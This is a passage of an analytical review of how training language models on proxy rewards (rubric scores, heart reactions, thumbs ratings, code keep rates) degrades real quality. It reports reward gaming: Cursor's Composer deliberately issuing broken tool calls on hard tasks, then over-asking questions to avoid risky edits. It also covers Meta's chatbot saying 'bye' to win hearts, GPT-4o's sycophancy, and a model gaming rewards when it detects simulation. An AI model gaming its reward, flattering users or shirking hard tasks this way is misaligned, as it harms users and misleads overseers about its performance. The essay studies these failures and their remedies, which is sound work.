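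*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss mainly to adding up the criteria, rather than to judge error or omission. Adding them up lets minor points compensate for a missing decision, as in the fever example above. To test this, the researchers sorted the criteria into groups without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Appropriateness after training was then 34.9 instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. It was 27.1 when they cut the answers' length by 42%, and 25.3 when they changed the criteria's weights.

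The main comparisons therefore isolate different things.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge and stronger panel | Answers and rubric | Judge | Judge error |
| Panel with and without the rubric | Answers and judges | Use of the rubric | Omission, or the way criteria combine |
| Coverage and appropriateness | Answers and judge | Criteria | Something that coverage omits or underweights |
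| Training on a sum and on groups | Wording of the criteria | Combination | The way criteria combine |

A comparison made without the rubric cannot show whether the rubric leaves out criteria it should include or includes criteria it shouldn't, because a judge who never sees the rubric is affected by neither flaw. Either flaw could explain Mahmoud and colleagues' result.

### Remedies and their effects

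At every step, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten small ones. If half the criteria are removed, both keep a lead of 5 points on average. But the first keeps either all of its lead or none, while the second usually keeps between 3 and 7 points. Training should therefore reinforce a broad improvement more reliably than a trick that satisfies one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and removing criteria gives less protection against a template that satisfies many of them at once.

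Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average reference score over training steps 400 to 600. The score rose by 2.0 points in medicine, to 30.1%, and by 7.0 points in science, to 57.4%. Removing near-duplicate criteria together helped further, because any duplicate left in would keep rewarding the same behaviour. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result in medicine than dropping none.

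With dropout, scores still fell after the peak, by 16.4 points in science compared with 21.5 without it. Dropout barely changed the peaks. A developer who had the reference score could have stopped ordinary training at its peak and kept scores of 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, better than the late averages with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop. It also can't make up for criteria missing from the full rubric, because it only selects from that rubric.

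**Repairing rubrics before training.** Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions in a rubric before training on it. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, the answer might name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

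Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when a model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer. The researchers then trained three models on several kinds of rubric, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The smallest model's win rate, corrected for length, rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and 18.2% with the one-go rubrics. The strongest model's rose from 40.0% to 42.4% and 41.7%, respectively.

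These are final scores, so they don't show whether repaired rubrics delay the fall in quality. The researchers call the evidence about gaming indirect. The method can find only defects that its models recognise, and it uses no information about what users would complain about.

The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrites each rubric as two to five broad requirements, each with a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It also scores criteria in groups, so that a model gains little from an isolated easy point and a lot from completing a group. With four equally weighted criteria in a group, meeting one of them adds four times the chance that the answer meets the other three. If each of those three has a 50% chance, the gain is 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, half of what a plain sum would add. At 90% each, the gain is 2.9.

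This raised appropriateness after training from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. A simpler change, in which the judge read the whole original checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10, did equally well, with appropriateness at 36.7.

Both results are far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the addition that still happens between groups. But when they merged all the criteria into one requirement, which left nothing to add up, appropriateness was still only 36.9. That variant gave the model a weaker training signal, because in about two thirds of its groups of answers, every answer received the same reward. Even so, addition is unlikely to explain the whole loss, and omission and judge error could plausibly explain the rest.

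The researchers also suggest that the untrained model scored well on appropriateness partly because its answers were cautious and incomplete. But an ordinary fine-tuned model did better on both appropriateness and coverage, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as their method on coverage. It had learned to imitate answers from a public collection, each chosen from six candidates for its rubric score. Choosing the best of six applies much less optimisation pressure than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, which may be why the rubric was still a useful guide. The model may also have benefited from imitating a better writer. It did worse than the untrained model on separate tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

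**Scoring the best answers more accurately.** Zhang and colleagues show mathematically why errors in scoring do the most harm among high-scoring answers. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the probability and the bottom half gets less than 1%, so a judge that can only tell bad answers from mediocre ones helps very little.

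Their theory assumes that equally good answers receive equal rewards. This rules out the trick in the first section's worked example, which gave some bad answers higher rewards than honest ones of the same quality. In practice, a rubric must keep such answers from getting top scores as well as rank the good ones.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare two excellent answers and add what distinguished them to the rubric. A model trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger model's answers to health questions 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics by comparing one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%, and four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned GPT-4.1's preferences from the rubrics. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, rose less, from 0.300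 to 0.351.

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces an answer's influence on training when its rubric score is well above the score from a second judge that doesn't use the rubric. The answer counts in full if the gap is up to about 0.16, but its influence falls to about 49% at a gap of 0.2 and about 7% at 0.3. On HealthBench-Hard, the score from a third judge rose from 0.271 with standard training to 0.317 with this method, while the proxy score fell slightly, from 0.564 to 0.549. The third judge was necessary because the second one influenced training, so the model could have learned to exploit it too.

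### Judges and experts in place of users

None of these studies asked users to rate the trained models' answers. Their reference measures are judgements by other language models, which sometimes apply physicians' criteria. There is some evidence that language models apply such criteria competently. On 34 criteria from HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.57, when judging whether an answer's level of detail suited the question, which is close to the fault that rubric training seems to cause.

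Agreement of this kind shows that a judge applies the criteria roughly as physicians do, but not that the criteria cover what matters to patients. A parent with a feverish baby might find a 10,900-character answer frustrating or reassuring, and might change their mind after learning what was wrong with the child.

The science results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* show how much can depend on which model is used as the reference judge. Two judges compared the same pairs of answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in about 99% of the comparisons where it reached a consistent decision, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 90% of the time. A developer who used only one of these judges would have been confident in the result, whichever judge it was, but only the people who needed the answers could have said which model served them better.

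## Two live products trained on user reactions

Meta and Cursor have each trained a product on what people did while using it, so neither needed a language model or an expert to stand in for the user. Meta tuned versions of its Meta AI chatbot to get more heart reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains the agent on how programmers respond to its work. Both companies tried the tuned systems on real users, but they measured users' responses mostly through the kinds of behaviour they had optimised for, and didn't ask whether the product served users better.

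### Turning hearts into a reward

Meta AI users can hold a finger on a reply and select a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* because it is clearly positive, common enough at Meta's scale, and related to whether new users return. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

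They then trained a reward model, called P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart. They took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single probability. They trained it on a million replies from real conversations, each with up to ten earlier turns and labelled 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they raised the share to one in ten in the training data. On later conversations, P[Love] scored a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one about 85% of the time.

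A label of 0 can come from an angry user or from a happy one who never uses reactions. P[Love] also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals and was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues therefore expected P[Love] to improve mainly tone, and combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety.

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight of P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Choosing among four replies is mild selection, but they repeated it for around 10,000 steps.

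### The three-way test

Han and colleagues randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live Love reactions, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
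| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts and the aggressive version about 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this gain and 1% to 19% for the moderate version's gain. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person may send many, so the true intervals are probably wider and the moderate version's gain may not be distinguishable from zero.

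The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, but its results section reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because scores from this kind of reward model have no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual scale for such models, a gap of 0.25 gives the baseline's reply about a 56% chance of being preferred to the aggressive version's, which is a modest loss. But all three versions were trained on the helpfulness model's scores, so those scores can't serve as a reference measure.

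The goodbyes were the most visible side effect. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said "bye" in reply after reply. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone was also more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their replies were about the same length.

Han and colleagues report visible gaming only in the aggressive version, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But the moderate version also said goodbye more often. Its increase in goodbyes was about 60% of the aggressive version's, while its increase in hearts was about a third as large. In one example comparing the baseline and moderate versions, the reply with the higher P[Love] score answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

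The habit came from the training data. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. This is causal Goodhart, as in the earlier example of an assistant that invites users to say thanks.

If each extra goodbye was also twice as likely to receive a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may really have preferred that tone, but we can't tell how many from the number of hearts.

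### Why the prediction and the live result agreed

Before this test, Han and colleagues had checked P[Love] against ten other versions of the chatbot. Its average scores for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with live changes in the Love rate. Nobody had tuned those versions directly for hearts, so the result established P[Love]'s criterion validity but not whether it would remain valid under optimisation.

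P[Love] also ranked the three versions correctly after the tuning. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, compared with live gains of 9.7% and 28%. P[Love] predicts hearts and the live rate counts them, so if a goodbye earns a heart, both numbers rise. They could therefore agree even while the chatbot was cutting conversations short. The live test confirmed that the metric tracked user feedback, but the problem was in how well that feedback reflected users' experience.

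Users also leave no heart on 99.9% of replies. Per million replies, the aggressive version produced roughly 280 more hearts and 20,800 more goodbyes than the baseline. The Love rate could have risen even if most of those goodbyes annoyed people, because an annoyed user leaves no heart, the same result as for almost every other reply.

Meta calculated the rate by dividing hearts by prompts, which may have rewarded short conversations too. If each conversation earned as many hearts as before but contained 22% fewer prompts, the rate would rise by 28%. Han and colleagues don't report how long the conversations were, so we can't tell whether this contributed.

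They also don't report whether users of the tuned versions came back more often, although the link with retention was one reason for choosing hearts. The expected effect is tiny anyway. If hearts cause retention and the earlier analysis measured hearts per message, an increase from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

Han and colleagues suggest retention and trust as signals for future work. But Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* that a chatbot can raise retention in undesirable ways. For Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, they chose replies using a weighted combination of 26 predicted user behaviours. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only to make the user agree achieved 95% of the full combination's gain in predicted retention. The simulated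 users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. The full combination raised retention among real users, but the researchers did not measure changes in symptoms because surveys were impractical at that scale.

### A later report from Meta

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a different Meta product, which lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They also trained models to predict user reactions, but concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

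One reason was an "ending bias", in which users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The prediction therefore favoured flattery. This is close to what happened with hearts on Meta AI, and Nie and colleagues compare it to ChatGPT's flattery problem (see next section). Users also rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, saving it for the final answer, so the prediction favoured long answers over useful questions. The researchers kept two of the prediction models, but only to help choose examples for the model to imitate, which applies less optimisation pressure.

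The chatbot's main reward came from annotators' choices between replies, and training over-optimised that reward as well. For the twelfth version, a reward model trained on conversations from the live product scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time. For successful versions, this figure was usually between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%.

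Nie and colleagues could see that their metric was failing because they optimised for predicted preference but also measured use of the product. They now try to keep the first reward model's predicted preference for a new version below 65%. But they also aim to increase use, so use isn't an independent measure of whether people are better off.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's agent can edit files and run commands, and it runs on the company's own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model on live use. The software records how programmers respond to the current version and converts their responses into rewards. Training then adjusts the model's weights, and Cursor releases the new version if a set of tests, including the company's benchmark, CursorBench, shows no serious decline. One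 cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

The speed matters because people are reacting to almost the same model that the training adjusts. P[Love] was trained on reactions to older replies, and Meta then used it to score new ones. Training could therefore shift the model towards kinds of replies for which the old reactions were a poor guide.

Jackson and colleagues do not list all the rewards, but part of the reward comes from the agent's edits. *Continually improving our agent harness*, published by Heule and Katz in April, describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's project after a set time. For the other measure, a language model checks the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to a new feature,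 or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

The results for Composer 1.5 include similar measures. In a live comparison, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. If the first two measures were also part of the reward, the results show mainly that training improved the measures it was optimising. The shorter delay may also have reduced dissatisfied messages by itself.

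Users also change what they ask for, which complicates these metrics. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two email assistants. Both succeed on 90% of routine emails, but one succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the other on only 30%. The better assistant also writes more polished routine emails, so most of its users try a difficult one. As a result, its overall success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the worse assistant. Users could similarly give a better coding agent harder work and keep fewer of its edits. An agent could also raise its score by steering people towards easy requests.

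### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training can produce this behaviour without any intent. Suppose, for illustration, that success scores +1, failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, attempting the task scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call scores higher. If the chance is 80%, attempting the task averages +0.6, which is better than the 0 from a broken call.

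AutoLibra's scoring formula has a similar gap, because it leaves out sessions rated "not applicable", but nobody reported an agent exploiting it. Composer did exploit the gap in Cursor's rewards, on the hard tasks where programmers may need the most help. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. With a reward of −1 for a broken call, the honest attempt in the example becomes the better choice.

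Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the broken calls. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when tool errors rise well above the normal rate for a given tool and model. Such an alert could have detected the trick, but neither post connects the two.

In the other failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward penalised bad edits but not edits it never made. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, even when Composer should have gone ahead. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left the reward alone. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though the post does not give the new formula.

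Keep Rate alone could have hidden this problem, because it can rise when the agent makes only its safest edits, even if users get fewer of the edits they wanted. The rate has to be reported with the number of edits, which Cursor's published results don't include.

Composer asked too many questions, whereas Meta's thumbs-up model would have trained a chatbot to ask too few. Users may have wanted both products to behave in much the same way, and to ask questions only when a request was unclear. The two rewards encouraged opposite behaviour because they left out different things.

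### Do live users make gaming harder?

Jackson and colleagues say that live training creates more opportunities for gaming but makes it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing shows that the score is wrong. Real programmers have work to finish, and they complain or undo the edits when the agent's work is poor, so each attempt at gaming serves as a kind of bug report.

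A programmer who runs the model's code will often find out quickly if it doesn't work, and the next round of training can use that reaction. Simulations also have weaknesses. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

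But users' reactions alone did not correct either of Cursor's failures. Cursor's own rule discarded the broken calls before users' frustration could lower the reward. When the agent asked needless questions instead of editing, the reward did not penalise the missing edits. Staff caught that problem by watching the editing rate, which the model was not being trained to raise. Users' frustration helps only if the software records it and either the reward reflects it or staff consider it.

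Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but a developer still needs to find out whether it does. Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour, while a security flaw may take months to surface. Until programmers notice the flaw, they can't object to it, and the faulty edit counts as kept. A later section covers cases where users regret what they first approved.

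The argument is even weaker for a chatbot trained on heart reactions. Complaints and abandoned tasks can show that an agent is failing at its job, but a count of reactions can't reveal a chatbot's bad behaviour if that behaviour earns reactions. In live use on Meta AI, the aggressive version looked like the best of the three. Researchers found the unnecessary goodbyes by reading replies and counting how often one word appeared.

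*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes a claim similar to Cursor's, arguing that training a video recommender on direct user signals leads to less gaming than training it on a reward model. In its live test, training on direct signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. This supports using direct signals to raise watch time, but it doesn't show that they reduced gaming, because a recommender can also raise watch time with videos that people later wish they had skipped.

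Cursor has checks that don't depend on live reactions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it avoids editing when the user has only asked a question. These tests could reveal a model that edits too eagerly or asks too often, even if users' reactions don't. But Cursor designs and runs them itself. The accounts of both products come from the companies' own staff, and no outside group appears to have checked either account.

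## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also trained a live product on user reactions, and withdrew the result within days. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly by training it on a new reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, the company had tried the update on a random sample of users, who liked it.

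### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

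In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The two statements differ on how new the thumbs data was. In the shorter one, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down as signals it already uses to shape its models, but in the longer one it calls them an additional reward introduced in the April update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed not to have used the data this way before, after collecting it for years. Both statements could be true if earlier models learned from the data in another way, such as by imitating examples, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

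### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company believes the April changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary reward measures or how it combines the rewards, but a weighted sum is enough to show how this weakening can happen.

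In this invented example, a user shares a weak business plan and the model can give an honest or a flattering reply. The primary reward scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs reward, which predicts whether the user will approve, scores the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight w, the total is (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
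|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The primary reward always scores the honest reply 0.2 higher, but this gap counts for less as the primary reward's weight, 1 − w, shrinks. The flattering reply gets the higher combined reward once 0.5w is greater than 0.2(1 − w), which happens when w passes about 29%. Above that weight, training makes flattery more likely.

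Changes that each pass a test alone can still fail when combined. Suppose, using the same numbers, that two teams each add a reward with a weight of 20%, and that both rewards favour flattery as strongly as the thumbs reward does. When each team tests its own change, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. With both changes in place, the primary reward has only 60% of the weight and the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and it says that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually. However, the other changes it names concerned memory and fresher data, and may have had effects that this example doesn't represent.

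When the model switches to flattery, the total rises from 0.64 to 0.72, which hides a fall in the primary score from 0.8 to 0.6. The tutoring index hides a falling component in the same way. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own primary reward fell during training.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that an update goes through.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
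|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said that it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
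| A/B test | Thumbs, preferences between two replies, and usage, among a small number of users | Favourable |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and the company was researching related problems, such as models mirroring users and users becoming emotionally reliant on them, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The offline evaluations could have caught the fault only if some prompts had been likely to elicit flattery and the scoring had penalised it. For example, a maths test that scores only the answer gives full marks for a correct one even if the model also praises the user for asking.

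Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Their account of the expert testing also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If that is right, the testers had specifically identified the sycophancy.

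The update scored well in evaluations and A/B tests, but a few testers had doubts based on their impressions of it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the testers. The outcome supports him, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how much weight their doubts deserved at the time.

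### Why the A/B test favoured the update

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Randomisation makes the groups comparable, so if their rates of thumbs-up differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. But the company learns only about the effects it measures.

OpenAI evaluated the update with two measures closely related to the reward. One was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also added to the training. The other was side-by-side comparisons, in which users chose the reply they liked better at that moment. Both can favour an agreeable reply. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter more and score better on both measures, so the fault looks like an improvement. Testing with more users would only have measured the supposed improvement more precisely. Meta's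 controlled test of Love reactions had the same weakness.

The update also did better on usage, a less direct form of human feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. One of these, known internally as HH, became the April update. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The journalists give no figures for either difference.

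OpenAI used the A/B test to choose among candidate models, so the test was also part of the optimisation. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered users, choosing the one users liked best would tend to select a flattering one, even if training had not included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Choosing from a handful of candidates is weak selection, but it favoured flattery, as the reward did.

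OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that people returning to ChatGPT shows that it is useful. That will often be true, but people can also return for validation. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harms people, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it does show that a rise in use is poor evidence that people are better off.

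Serious harm to a few people would also have barely changed the test's averages. After replacing GPT-4o as the default, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people.

OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as the update launched. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The people in the A/B test had reacted differently, perhaps because each saw only their own conversations, where praise can seem deserved. On social media, people could see that ChatGPT was praising everyone. The users who complained may also have been unusual. OpenAI has not published a survey of whether the April version served its users well, so we don't know how many shared the complaint.

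Some people valued GPT-4o's warmth. When OpenAI was about to retire the model in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and Fortune (2026) reported that many of them objected, partly because its successor, GPT-5.2, seemed cold. OpenAI had withdrawn the April version long before, so they were not defending that update. Their attachment also doesn't show whether the model served them well, because people sometimes approve of responses that serve them badly, as the next section describes.

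### What OpenAI claims about the cause

In its longer statement, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that the changes for user feedback, memory and fresher data may each have contributed to the shift towards agreeable replies, and that the thumbs signal "likely" amplified it. Memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from past conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it and compare the two models, but it describes no such comparison in either statement.

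Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams found the cause to be training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. But they describe no experiment to support this, and another part of their report complicates it. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Yet the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic. If OpenAI had already used thumbs data in some form, as its shorter statement suggests, that data could have affected both versions.

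OpenAI also hasn't published the weight of the thumbs reward or the amount of training, so outsiders can't tell how much optimisation pressure it took to produce the fault. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a thumbs reward alone, but much better evidence about OpenAI's checks, because the model passed its A/B test and OpenAI still judged it unacceptable within days of release.

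### Changes to launch review

OpenAI now says that behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, can block a launch even if the A/B results are good and the only evidence against the model is people's impressions. Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The company also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, improve its A/B tests, and list known limitations when it announces updates.

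In some cases, OpenAI plans to run an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. Volunteers may not be typical users, but they can describe a fault that no existing metric covers, whereas a thumbs-down doesn't identify what was wrong.

In the shorter statement, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This addresses the right problem, because someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may feel differently after losing money on it. But OpenAI did not explain in either statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had helped would provide a new kind of evidence. Counting how many users return would be easier but would repeat the weakness of the April test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head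 of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Measuring sycophancy after GPT-4o

The first large change in measurement came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paid users.

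These A/B tests fixed the main flaw of the April test because they measured the suspected fault as well as users' approval. However, the sycophancy score had also become a proxy, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the scoring method in its tests was independent of the one in training. If it was the same, the results show that the model learned to score well by that method and that this carried over to live conversations, but they can't show whether the method detects every kind of flattery or also penalises encouragement that people reasonably want.

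The 2026 system cards put more emphasis on severe harms. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran long conversations between the model and simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and measured the share of replies that complied with its policies. The card's safety section gives no separate score for sycophancy. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reviewed replies during live experiments and saw no increase in undesirable ones. It says it will investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

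Zvi's *GPT 5.5* criticises the same kind of measure in the card for a related model, because it measures whether a reply broke a policy, not whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A sycophantic reply, such as praise for a hopeless business plan, may harm the user without breaking any policy on mental health.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes similar simulated conversations. It also includes tests in which a user suggests a diagnosis or a moral judgement, and a monitor model checks the main model's reasoning for signs that the suggestion influenced the answer. These tests come close to measuring sycophancy, but they measure how easily the monitor can detect the influence, not how often the main model adopts the suggestion.

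OpenAI has also begun to simulate launches. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. Language models then check these replies for known faults and for new ones. Such a test could have exposed the April update's sycophancy, because it uses realistic conversations and does not reward replies for being popular with users. But sycophancy would have had to be listed among the known faults or found in the search for new ones.

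In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not ordinary flattery. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 10.6 cases of encouraging dependence per 100,000 replies, slightly below the 12.6 measured for the previous model, but the actual rate was 32.1. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would respond to a model that keeps agreeing with them.

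## Approval ratings and later regret in Claude conversations

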